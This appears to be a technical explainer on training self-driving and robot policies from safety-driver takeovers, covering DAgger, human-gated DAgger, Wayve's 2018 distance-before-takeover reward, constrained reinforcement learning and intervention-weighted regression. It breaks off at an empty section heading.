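# Learning driving policies from safety-driver takeovers

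## How a takeover becomes training data

A safety driver watches an automated vehicle and can take control of it at any moment. Companies developing self-driving cars put safety drivers in their test vehicles. Anyone using partial automation in a production car has much the same job, since the system steers and sets the speed while the human supervises and stays responsible. A takeover is the moment the human takes control from the software, and the correction is what the human does from then until handing control back.

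Safety drivers take over to prevent crashes, but each takeover also leaves a recording of a situation that the software was handling badly, or that the driver expected it to handle badly. Researchers have trained driving software on such recordings since the late 2010s. The recordings are appealing because takeovers happen anyway and tend to cluster around the software's weak spots, and because nobody has to define good driving in advance. But a takeover reflects a person's judgement, often made in a hurry, and the car does not record the reasons for it, so the software may learn to avoid takeovers without learning to avoid danger.

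### One takeover, second by second

A learned policy is driving a car behind a van through a city at 50 km/h. The policy is a function that maps what the car observes to steering and speed commands, or to a planned path. The van slows down, but the policy brakes too gently and the gap starts to shrink. No warning sounds because the software has detected nothing wrong, so the safety driver has to spot the problem unaided. People are poor at this. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) links passive monitoring of an automated car to lower vigilance and slower reactions.

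It is hard to say how much slower, because studies usually start timing at an alarm. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives a mean of 2.72 seconds over 520 cases from the literature, with single-study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and calculates 1.14 seconds for 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis that follows California's reporting rule, says Google's test drivers needed 0.83 seconds on average, but this is also timed from the alert and leaves out the time a person needs to perceive the problem. Our driver behind the van gets no alert, so perception time has to be added.

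For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) gathered 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance, each with video and vehicle signals from ten seconds before to ten seconds after the switch to manual control. They reviewed the takeovers manually and kept 6,206, dropping unclear cases and those where the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system disengaged, with a median lead of only 0.08 seconds.

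The danger often peaks after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou track time-to-collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives four seconds. In takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual control. Among 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, 78.5% reached a lower time-to-collision in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. The median conflict in this group took about 2.1 seconds to resolve. Once the conflict is resolved, our driver lets the van pull away, settles back into the lane and presses a button to hand control back to the policy.

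The most dangerous second of the recording often comes after the safety driver has taken over and is already responding correctly. A training method that counts automated driving before the switch as bad and human driving after it as good therefore separates good actions from bad ones roughly correctly, but it also counts the dangerous states just after the switch as good.

Three pieces of information survive in the recording: when the driver acted, what the driver did, and all the time the driver did nothing.

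The timing of a takeover shows that the car's behaviour had crossed some line, which *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats as a threshold on the human's tolerance for error. Since the mistake came before the reaction, many methods treat the last seconds of automated driving before a takeover as faulty, but they disagree on how far back to go. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) goes back one second to attach verbal labels to what the car saw, whereas *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which uses logs from production cars, goes back six. The fault may not lie in any single command during that window. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. They took over after stretches in which progress had stalled or reversed, but the quality of the robot's action at that instant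 hardly differed between the moments when they stepped in and the moments when they did not. Whether drivers behave like people watching a robot arm is an open question, though it seems plausible that they do.

The correction demonstrates how to get out of trouble, but it may not be a very good demonstration. Corrections scored worse on Teegavarapu and colleagues' measure than ordinary demonstrations by people doing the same tasks.

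The third signal is the absence of a takeover, which covers most of any drive. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a sign that the driver found the car's behavior good enough, even if they might have driven differently. This signal takes no extra work to collect, but it is the easiest of the three to misread, because a distracted driver also doesn't take over.

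### States, rewards and values

To train a policy on takeovers, researchers describe driving as a sequence of decisions, perhaps ten per second. At each step, the state of the world includes the car's position and speed, the lane markings, and nearby vehicles. The policy picks an action, such as two degrees of steering and light braking, and the action helps determine the next state. The policy receives only an observation of the state from cameras and other sensors, which may miss things the driver sees.

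A reward is a number that scores an action in a state. A designer might give one point for each metre travelled and subtract 100 points for a crash. Reinforcement learning searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that collects the most reward over time.

Most methods discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below one. The choice of γ strongly affects how much a takeover penalty counts against the decisions that led to it. At ten decisions per second, a 100-point penalty five seconds ahead is 50 steps away. It counts as about 60 points now if γ = 0.99, but only half a point if γ = 0.9, in which case the gentle braking that began the trouble adds almost no penalty.

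A value function estimates the total discounted reward, or cost, of taking an action in a state and then following the policy. Braking gently behind a van has a high value when the van is cruising and a low one when its brake lights are on, even though nothing bad has happened yet in either case. The learner adjusts its estimate for each state towards the reward it received there plus the estimated value of the next state. Over many updates, a penalty at the moment of takeover lowers the estimates for earlier states, so it can affect driving several seconds before the takeover.

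### Copying, drifting and DAgger

Behavioural cloning uses no rewards. It records humans driving and trains the policy by supervised learning to produce the same actions in the same states. Researchers applied it to lane keeping as early as the 1980s. Training minimises the average mismatch between the policy's actions and the human drivers' actions, but only over states the human drivers visited, so the policy can perform badly in other states.

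If the policy steers slightly too far left, the car ends up a little closer to the kerb than the human drivers usually were. The policy has fewer examples to copy there, so its next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action in states the expert visits and T the number of steps. An error can happen at any of the T steps, and each one can spoil up to T further steps, so the expected number of errors can grow as T²ε. For one minute of driving at ten decisions per second and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 360 wrong steps out of 600, compared with 0.6 if errors did not lead to more errors.

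That worst case applies when a policy chooses its actions from a list. Steering angles are continuous, so a policy never matches the expert's exactly, and the errors can then be worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some control problems, even ones where disturbances die out by themselves, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. This result need not hold for more elaborate policies that commit to several actions at once or choose among several possible manoeuvres, or for plain cloning if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states.

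Recent driving models still encounter situations that are rare in their training data. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined SimLingo, a camera-based model trained on recordings of an expert's driving. They used a closed-loop test, where the model's own actions determine what it encounters next. Near-collisions were frequent in the test but largely missing from the training data, and collisions accounted for about 80% of the failed routes.

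Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts by training a policy on expert drives. That policy then drives, the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the next policy trains on all the examples collected so far. After several rounds, the training data include states near the kerb and the expert's actions for getting back from them. In the early rounds the expert may also control the car for a fraction β of the steps, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with situations that later policies will never encounter.

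With enough rounds, the learner's extra cost relative to the expert falls from order T²ε to order uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. It is small when an expert can undo a mistake within a few steps. When an expert cannot, u may grow as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears. For a car, the guarantee is therefore most useful where a driver who takes over can still correct the mistake. Zhong and colleagues, whose expert is a program with access to complete information about the simulated scene, used a variant of DAgger to cut the share of samples within a tenth of a second of collision by 45%.

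*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why a person at the wheel cannot label every state the way a program can. If the learner has full control, the human's steering has no effect on the car. People steer by feeling and seeing how the car responds, and without that response their labels get worse. If β is above zero, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whose command reaches the car. This feels like a lag in the controls, so the human naturally steers harder, much as pilots can set an aircraft oscillating by over-correcting. Labelling the recording afterwards avoids the lag but is tiring, and Spencer and colleagues add that much of the effort goes into states that neither the expert nor a competent learner would ever visit. Kelly and colleagues therefore propose human-gated DAgger, in which the human decides when control changes hands, as a safety driver already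 does.

### Overriding now, counting later

Reinforcement learning has its own way of making room for takeovers. A constrained decision problem gives each step a cost c as well as a reward r, and asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t]  subject to  E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

where E is the average over possible drives and d is the limit. For a car, r might be progress along the route and c might be 1 whenever the safety driver has to step in. The usual method of solution, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain, replaces the limit by a price λ and maximises r − λc. The price goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and comes down when there is room to spare. If a metre of progress earns one point and λ stands at 50, a manoeuvre that gains 30 metres but is sure to provoke a takeover does not pay.

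A limit on average cost does not forbid any particular crash. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish it from a constraint that must hold at every instant, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles, which is hard to learn and which engineers often enforce with a separate mechanism outside the policy. A safety driver serves both kinds of constraint. The driver acts as the outside mechanism by overriding the policy's action to limit harm immediately, and the recorded takeover adds to the cost that shapes the policy later.

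*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines both roles in one algorithm, with a trained expert program in place of the driver. At each step, a switch checks how likely the expert would be to choose the learner's action. If that probability is below a threshold η, the car takes the expert's action instead and c becomes 1 for that step. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on the risk during training, which depends on how often the expert itself chooses unsafe actions and becomes tighter with a stricter threshold. A human driver has no explicit η and, unlike the switch, reacts with a delay.

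Overrides alone are not enough to train a policy to drive alone, because the learner is also credited with the reward the car earns while the expert drives. A policy that constantly triggers overrides can therefore score well in training but fail as soon as the expert is gone. Peng and colleagues prevent this by capping the expected number of overrides per drive. But overrides are only a proxy for danger. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may save money, while a robot is less safe when it doesn't get the help it needs.

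A takeover can enter training in at least five ways, and methods often combine them. Spencer and colleagues, for example, end the episode at the takeover, train the policy to imitate the correction, and label the states before the takeover.

| Use of the takeover | What enters training | Information used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of an episode | The drive counts as over; later steps add nothing to the policy's score | Timing | Spencer and colleagues |
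| Demonstration | The human's commands become examples to copy | Correction | Kelly and colleagues |
| Label on earlier states | Driving just before the takeover counts as bad, undisturbed driving as good enough | Timing and silence | Spencer and colleagues |
| Cost | Each override adds a penalty or counts towards a limit | Timing | Peng and colleagues |
| Preference between actions | The expert's action must score higher than the learner's own in the same state | Correction | Peng and colleagues |

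## Rewarding distance driven before a takeover: Wayve's 2018 trial

The simplest way to use a takeover is to end the training episode there. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at Wayve, a British self-driving company founded in 2017, built a training method on this idea and tested it on a real car (*Learning to Drive in a Day*, 2018). Reinforcement learning had steered a real car once before, in 2007, when Riedmiller and colleagues trained one to follow a GPS track using a reward computed from its distance to the track. Wayve's software relied only on a camera, and its training signal came from a safety driver's takeovers instead of a computed distance.

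### The car and the reward

The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg, with added motors for the brake and steering. It drove on 250 metres of private road. The policy received the image from one forward-facing camera on the roof, plus the car's speed and steering angle. It output a steering angle and a target speed, and a conventional controller adjusted the throttle to match that speed. All training ran on a computer in the car.

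The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. An episode ended when the driver took control or when the car went faster than 10 km/h. A takeover carried no separate penalty, so the learner lost only the reward it would have collected by driving on.

Speed multiplied by time is distance, so adding up the speed at every step until the episode ends gives the distance driven. The value of a state is therefore the average distance the car will drive from there before the driver takes over or the car breaks the speed cap. That value may be 100 metres for a car in the middle of its lane and perhaps two metres for a car with a wheel on the verge.

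Earlier work had rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane. Kendall and colleagues decided against this because such a system can only be as good as the intuition behind the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), supports this decision. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 rewarded behaviour that a good driver sometimes has to abandon, such as keeping to the lane centre or not changing lanes. They were confident that four papers, including Wayve's, did not.

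### How the car learned from a takeover

The trial used deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a standard method that trains two neural networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function, written Q(s, a) for an action a in a state s.

A training episode starts with the car in the middle of the lane. At every step the actor picks a steering angle and a speed, and the software adds random noise so the car also tries actions the actor would not have picked. Each noise value depends partly on the previous one, so the car tends to wander rather than twitch as it would with independent noise. Stronger noise covers more situations but is harder for the safety driver to anticipate, so Kendall and colleagues had to tune it with the driver's comfort in mind. The software stores every step as a record of the state, the action, the reward r, the next state s′ and a flag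 d, which is 1 if the episode ended there and 0 otherwise.

After the takeover, the driver steers the car back to the middle of the lane. Meanwhile the software runs 250 rounds of optimisation, which take about 25 seconds. In each round it draws 64 stored steps, favouring those where the critic's estimate was furthest off, and moves the critic's estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, π(s′))

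where π(s′) is the action the actor would take next. The takeover enters the training only through d: on the last step, d = 1 removes the second term and leaves only the current speed.

Suppose the car drives at a steady 10 km/h and γ is 0.9, the value used in the trial. With no takeover ahead, each step is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. The last step before a takeover is worth 10, the one before it 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, and the one before that about 27.

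The software then adjusts the actor so that it picks actions the critic scores more highly. If the critic has learned to give low values to steering to the right near the right-hand verge, the actor steers less to the right there. The software does not use the driver's own steering after the takeover to make this adjustment.

### A horizon of about two seconds

A state's value exactly equals the distance left to drive before a takeover only if future rewards are not discounted. With γ = 0.9, a future reward's weight falls by 10% with each decision, and Kendall and colleagues' diagram of the on-board software gives a rate of ten decisions per second (10 Hz). The table shows a state's value at constant speed when a takeover lies ahead, as a share of its value when none does. The column for γ = 0.99 is for comparison.

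| Time until the takeover | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 41% | 5% |
| 1 second | 65% | 10% |
| 2 seconds | 88% | 18% |
| 5 seconds | 99% | 39% |

At γ = 0.9 and 10 km/h, the discounted distance cannot exceed 2.8 metres, while the road was 250 metres long. The learner was in effect maximising the distance it would cover in the next second or two.

That is enough for keeping to a lane at jogging speed, where bad steering shows quickly, but it would not be enough to correct the gentle braking behind the van. In Wayve's simulator, 0.9 was among the settings that worked best.

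A short horizon also overvalues speed. Seven more steps at 10 km/h followed by a takeover are worth 52, while driving at 5 km/h forever without a takeover is worth 50. This probably did no harm on an empty road where the car could hold its lane at either speed. In traffic, the same discounting would reward driving fast into a takeover more than slowing down to avoid one. Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm and argue that, for drives with a definite end, the task itself should not discount rewards.

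Knox and colleagues test whether a reward function gives a higher score to a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes than to one that stays parked. Of the nine functions they tested this way, seven scored the crash higher. Wayve's was not among the nine, but it would also fail, since a parked car earns nothing and a car that crashes halfway along the road is rewarded for 125 metres. This is useful during training because a learner penalised too heavily for crashing may stop moving, and a failed attempt does little harm at 10 km/h with a safety driver on board. The same reward would be wrong for a car with nobody there to take over.

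### Results on 250 metres of road

Kendall and colleagues tested two versions of the learner. One worked directly from the camera's pixels. The other worked from a short code produced by a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it from the code. They compared both with two baselines that needed no training, one that took random actions and one that drove straight ahead at constant speed.

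| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead | none | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| DDPG from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| DDPG from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | no takeover | 0 |

The straight-ahead baseline shows that the road curved enough to need steering. The version with compressed images learned to drive the whole road in 15 minutes. The total distance driven in its training episodes was less than the length of the road, so the policy must have driven part of the route without having trained there.

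These are the best results for each version, with no figures for how much the runs varied, and they come from one short road without traffic. The networks started from random values, but the team had already used a simulator to choose the learning rate, the noise, the discount factor and other settings. The 15 minutes don't include that work. The simulator was also a poor guide to the effect of compressing the images, which made little difference there but cut the number of training episodes by two thirds on the real road.

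### The undo command

The safety driver ran the experiment with four commands. "Train" started an episode with noise and learning, "test" ran the policy as it stood, and "done" finished the session. "Undo" deleted the last episode and restored the networks to their state before it, because optimisation began as soon as an episode ended and a bad record could already have changed the policy.

Drivers needed "undo" because they sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the policy's driving, usually because someone else wanted to use the road. The software treated such a takeover like any other, with d = 1 and no future reward. If the episode had stayed in the data, the critic would have learned that a well-centred car was about to fail. The best run had only 11 episodes, so a single false ending would have been a large part of the evidence.

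So the reward was the distance driven before a takeover that the driver blamed on the policy. The driver decided when to take over and whether the policy was to blame, and the car's sensors could not determine either. Wang and Zhou had to decide whether the policy was to blame long afterwards, from video.

When the driver takes over also affects the learning. In the simulator, ending episodes at the first signs of trouble produced a better policy. On the real road, the driver took over once the car had left its lane and could not recover. The simulator result suggests that the car would learn better if the driver stepped in sooner, at least up to the point where takeovers become unnecessary and start to mark good driving as bad.

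A cautious safety driver and a relaxed one would thus give the same policy different rewards. Knox and colleagues make this point about miles per disengagement, a figure that companies testing self-driving cars in California must report and that is close to what Wayve's car was maximising. A cautious driver lowers that figure while preventing collisions, and a relaxed one can raise it while letting collisions happen. The figure also doesn't measure how bad the outcome would have been without the takeover. In Wayve's reward, a takeover sets d to 1 whether it stops the car from hitting a pedestrian or from driving onto a strip of grass.

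### Avoided turns and rare takeovers

Kendall and colleagues point out that a car with this reward may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across oncoming traffic in Britain. If these turns often end in a takeover and driving straight on seldom does, the policy gets more reward by never turning. The reward doesn't depend on reaching a destination, so a car that keeps circling an empty block scores very well. The trial could not show this behaviour because its road had no turns to avoid. Kendall and colleagues suggest addressing the problem by making the reward depend on a route command.

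Wayve's next system did have route commands. Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, trained it to copy about 30 hours of human driving in a European city and told it at each junction to turn left, turn right or go straight. The single-camera version regularly drove past narrow side roads it should have turned into. It was not trained with a takeover reward, and Hawke and colleagues attributed the failure to the camera's limited view. But the safety driver now knew the route, took over when the car did not follow it, and recorded the takeover as "disobeyed navigation", so skipping a turn no longer avoided a takeover.

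The other weakness that Kendall and colleagues name is that the training signal weakens as the policy improves, because takeovers become rarer. The speed reward still arrives at every step, but it carries little information about steering. The end of the episode distinguishes good steering from bad, and at γ = 0.9 each ending is informative about only the last couple of seconds. Random driving produced 34 endings in 250 metres, while the best trained policy produced none and so could learn nothing more about leaving the lane from the same road.

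The 2019 system illustrates the problem in a city. Its best version on the main route test drove 5.8 km at 306 metres per takeover, or about 19 takeovers in total, while the recordings of human drivers contained 735,000 training frames, each with a human action to copy. That system was still far from human standard, and takeovers become rarer as a policy improves. A policy that needed a takeover only every 10,000 km would have to drive ten million kilometres to collect a thousand.

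### What became of the reward at Wayve

Wayve soon stopped using distance before a takeover as its main training signal. By 2019, Hawke and colleagues were counting takeovers and sorting them by type to measure the system, but not training on them. They called learning from corrective interventions a vital direction for future work. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes the change as a shift in emphasis and says that an efficient learner needs both demonstrations and mistakes. It lists takeovers as a signal for "negative reinforcement learning" and the driver's corrections as examples for supervised learning.

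Two years later, Wayve researchers including Kendall were blunter. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) wrote that training in which the learner must drive to gather its own data is "unlikely to have impact beyond toy reasoning problems" because it is slow and expensive to scale. They still wanted a driving reward, since copying people may not lead to better-than-human driving, and they listed it among the field's open and largely unexplored problems.

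Kendall, by then Wayve's chief executive, described training on large, varied driving datasets in a later Sequoia Capital interview, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, with extra weight on situations the system handles badly. He did not mention rewarding distance before a takeover, but he recalled another 2018 experiment, in which a small network learned to predict a 30-by-3-pixel picture of the road ahead and the policy was trained inside those predictions. This kind of training needs no safety driver, and Wayve has since developed much larger predictive models.

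## Copying the driver's corrections: human-gated DAgger

Wayve's software discarded the driver's steering after each takeover. Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues published the same year, trains the policy to copy that steering. It uses no reward and doesn't penalize takeovers.

### One round of training

Training begins with behavioural cloning on ordinary human drives. The resulting policy then drives while the human watches. Kelly and colleagues call the states that the human considers safe the permitted set, P. Nobody has to define P in advance, because the human reveals its edges by taking over there. A gating function g keeps track of who is driving:

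g(x) = 0 if the state x is in P, and 1 if it is not

In round i, the car carries out the command

π_i(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N,i(o)

where π_H(x) is the human's command and π_N,i(o) is the current policy's. Since g is always 0 or 1, either the human or the policy has full control and their commands never mix. The human responds to the full state x, while the policy has only the observation o from its sensors. If a driver brakes for a child whom the sensors miss, the policy gets an example of braking on an empty road. Zhong and colleagues limit their expert program to the policy's field of view to avoid such examples, which is hard to do with a human.

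The software stores a pair (o, π_H(x)) for every step with g = 1 and nothing from the policy's own driving. After the round it adds the new pairs to the dataset D, which still contains the original human drives, and trains the next policy on all of it. A typical loss for this kind of copying is the squared error:

L(π) = average of ‖π(o) − a‖² over all pairs (o, a) in D

The formula for g assumes that the human takes over the moment the car leaves P. Real drivers need time to notice and react, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks where a human can't do this quickly.

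### Does the human need full control?

DAgger randomly switches control between the human and the policy, which feels to the human like a lag in the controls and makes their labels worse. Raising β, the human's share of the steps, eases the problem but makes the data more like that from ordinary cloning, and at β = 1 the two are the same. Kelly and colleagues see no clear way to choose a good β in advance. Finding one by trial on a real car would be expensive, and each value tried would also change how safe the training is.

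*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence that people give better labels when they can feel the result. Ten people each taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by steering it throughout and once by labelling, afterwards, the states its policy had reached. After 60 trajectories, the policies trained on steering succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on labels 40%. The study did not test a coin toss or takeovers, so it supports only part of the argument for HG-DAgger.

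Other evidence suggests that sharing control can help. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) blended the operator's command with the policy's during corrections to a robot arm. The operator's share grew when the two commands disagreed, when the policy was uncertain, or when the operator pushed hard. With experienced operators, the resulting policies beat HG-DAgger on four of five tasks, and by at least 30 percentage points on the two real-world tasks. The gains were smaller with data from novices. DAgger's problem may therefore be the random switching more than the sharing. Drivers would probably gain less from blending, since a steering wheel and pedals are much easier to operate than an arm that moves along six axes.

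### Weaving between parked cars

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road, where the car had to weave between parked cars about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy's input was a short list of numbers rather than images: the car's position, heading and speed, its distance to the edges of the lane, and its distance to the nearest parked car ahead in each lane.

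Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 human-labelled steps. Five rounds followed, each meant to add 2,000 labels. DAgger's β began at 0.85 and shrank by 15% after each round. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two, with fewer collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag had begun to degrade the labels.

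HG-DAgger's last round yielded fewer than 2,000 labels because the policy had become good enough to avoid unsafe states without help. Training therefore reduced the need for takeovers, at least on a road where nothing else moved. But a better policy gives the driver less to correct, so HG-DAgger also ran short of corrections, as Wayve's learner did.

The team then trained and tested policies on a real car, an MG-GS, with a simulated two-lane road and simulated parked cars. An expert driver who could see the simulated scene had a second steering wheel and set of pedals, took over by turning the wheel, and handed back control with a button. Another person served as the safety driver. The expert, whose takeovers trained the policy, therefore never had to prevent a real collision with a parked car, and might have taken over earlier if the parked cars had been real.

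| Policy on the real car | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The last column compares how often each policy used each steering angle with how often humans did, and zero would mean a perfect match.

The reported rates imply that cloning and DAgger were each tested over only about one kilometre. We can conclude almost nothing from one collision against none at that distance. The six road departures are harder to attribute to chance. If cloning and HG-DAgger left the road equally often over equal distances, and each departure were independent, the probability that all six happened under cloning would be about 1 in 64. Kelly and colleagues say that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance, and they treat the result as a reason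 to test the method further on real cars.

### A risk threshold from the driver's takeovers

HG-DAgger also produces an estimate of where the finished policy is likely to drive badly. The policy is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks trained for the same task. In familiar states the networks tend to propose similar commands, and in unfamiliar ones they tend to disagree. Kelly and colleagues measure this disagreement as doubt:

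d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂

Here C is the covariance matrix of the networks' commands. Its diagonal holds the variances for steering and speed, and doubt is the length of the vector they form.

Suppose three networks output steering angles of 2, 4 and 6 degrees (variance 4) and speeds of 3, 3 and 6 metres per second (variance 3). Doubt is then √(4² + 3²) = 5. If the angles differed by 0.1 degrees and the speeds by 0.1 metres per second, doubt would be about 0.01. Doubt depends on the units, so its value means little by itself.

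In *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer had already let the policy act only if its doubt was below a limit and its command was close enough to the expert's. But they gave no method for choosing the limit on doubt. HG-DAgger logs the policy's doubt at each human takeover and sets the limit, τ, to the mean of the last quarter of the log. Earlier entries come from policies that further training has since replaced, while the last few alone would be too little data.

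Suppose the log contains 12 takeovers and the last three happened at doubts of 5, 4.5 and 2.5. Then τ, the mean of those three, is 4, and the estimated safe set contains every state with a doubt of 4 or less. The takeover at 2.5 happened inside this set. Unless the averaged takeovers all have the same doubt, at least one will fall below the mean, so the estimated set will include states that the human judged unsafe.

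Even so, the threshold separated good starting points from bad ones in simulation. Kelly and colleagues started the trained policy from similar positions, headings and speeds on either side of the threshold. When it started inside the estimated safe set, it had about one collision and one road departure every 1,650 metres. When it started outside, it had a collision every 130 metres and a departure about every 80. Departures lasted 1.6 seconds when it started inside and 3.7 seconds when it started outside.

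In a second test, on 40 random layouts of parked cars, the team used doubt to predict whether each point was free road or was off the road or inside an obstacle. The learned threshold was close to the best possible one on every measure they tried. But free road is only a rough stand-in for safety, because a car there may already be unable to avoid a crash.

Doubt mainly measures how unfamiliar a situation is. It can also miss a bad command if the networks all learned it from the same recordings. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) argues that measuring unfamiliarity is not enough, because some familiar situations leave no room for error. A policy may have driven through a narrow gap between two lorries many times and still be likely to scrape one. The method adds a learned estimate of the chance that the policy will complete its task, and sets the thresholds for both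 measures according to how often the human is willing to step in.

Kelly and colleagues used τ only to assess the finished policy. They suggest that a car could also use it to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller, so the takeovers would still help with safety after training.

### What the loss rewards

In the earlier example, the policy brakes too gently behind a van. The driver takes over when the gap has shrunk to 12 metres and brakes hard for two seconds. At ten steps per second, the dataset gains 20 examples of hard braking at a short gap. It gains no examples from the seconds before the takeover, when the policy should have braked harder.

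The loss is lower the more closely the policy matches the driver's recovery. A policy that lets the gap shrink to 12 metres every time and then brakes just as the driver did has no error on these 20 examples. The loss has no term for takeovers or near-collisions, so a policy can keep causing them without penalty if it recovers as the driver did.

HG-DAgger can still learn to avoid trouble indirectly. The original drives include humans keeping a safe distance, and a network that learns to brake hard at 12 metres may also brake harder at 15. A driver who dislikes the new policy's late braking may take over sooner in the next round, which adds examples of earlier braking. None of this is guaranteed, because DAgger's bound relies on labels for the states that the learner visits, and HG-DAgger leaves most of those unlabelled. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) object that such methods usually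 ignore the information in periods without takeovers.

The later the driver takes over, the less the policy learns about how to prevent the mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the human takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid hitting trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

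A policy trained on corrections can also learn to make recovery motions when none are needed. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on four tasks with two kinds of correction. Operators either reacted to what the arm was doing or wore a headset that displayed the policy's planned motion, so they could take over before a mistake. Policies trained on the reactive corrections made unnecessary recovery motions about ten times as often, even in runs that succeeded. A car trained on reactive corrections might similarly brake hard behind a van that is a safe distance ahead.

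Early corrections alone did not reliably improve HG-DAgger, though. Its success rate rose on two tasks, fell on one and stayed the same on the fourth. A mix of two early and three reactive episodes beat either kind alone on all four tasks. On the task of putting a lemon in a drawer, the mix reached 60%, compared with 36% for early corrections and 20% for reactive ones. Each figure comes from only 25 test runs, but the pattern suggests that a policy needs examples of both avoiding mistakes and recovering from them.

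Copying also assumes that the corrections are consistent. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot's policy eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. On the road, one driver might brake behind a stopped van while another steers around it. A policy trained to minimise squared error can average the two, braking a little and steering a little, which may be worse than either.

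### Keeping the policy's own driving

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, object to discarding everything the policy did on its own. A policy retrained without those steps may behave quite differently from the last one and make new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps the human's steps and the policy's steps in separate datasets, draws equally many from each, and minimises

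‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

where I marks steps from corrections and R marks the rest. If a dataset has 1,000 steps of correction and 9,000 of the policy's own, each correction step counts nine times as much as each of the others.

The tests used a simulated robot arm, with 30 initial demonstrations and three rounds of corrections. At threading a rod through a ring, HG-DAgger reached 75.3% success and the weighted method 87.3%. At loading a coffee machine, the rates were 69.6% and 87.5%. The weighted method did almost as well when trained on the data HG-DAgger had collected, so most of the gain came from the loss rather than from better corrections. The equal weighting also mattered, since simply pooling all the steps gave 74.7% on the threading task.

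The second term rewards the policy for repeating its own actions, including those just before a takeover. This is awkward for driving, because the policy learns to copy the gentle braking behind the van. Mandlekar and colleagues want the policy to keep returning to places where it has corrections to use. That makes sense for a robot arm that must get through a difficult insertion to finish its task, but a car doesn't need to return to near-collisions to finish its drive.

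The method also depends on how good the policy's own actions are. Smith and colleagues used it in simulation but found that including the policy's own segments lowered performance on real robots, probably because those segments were worse than in simulation. They replaced the policy's segments with the original human demonstrations and kept the equal weighting.

### HG-DAgger in current work

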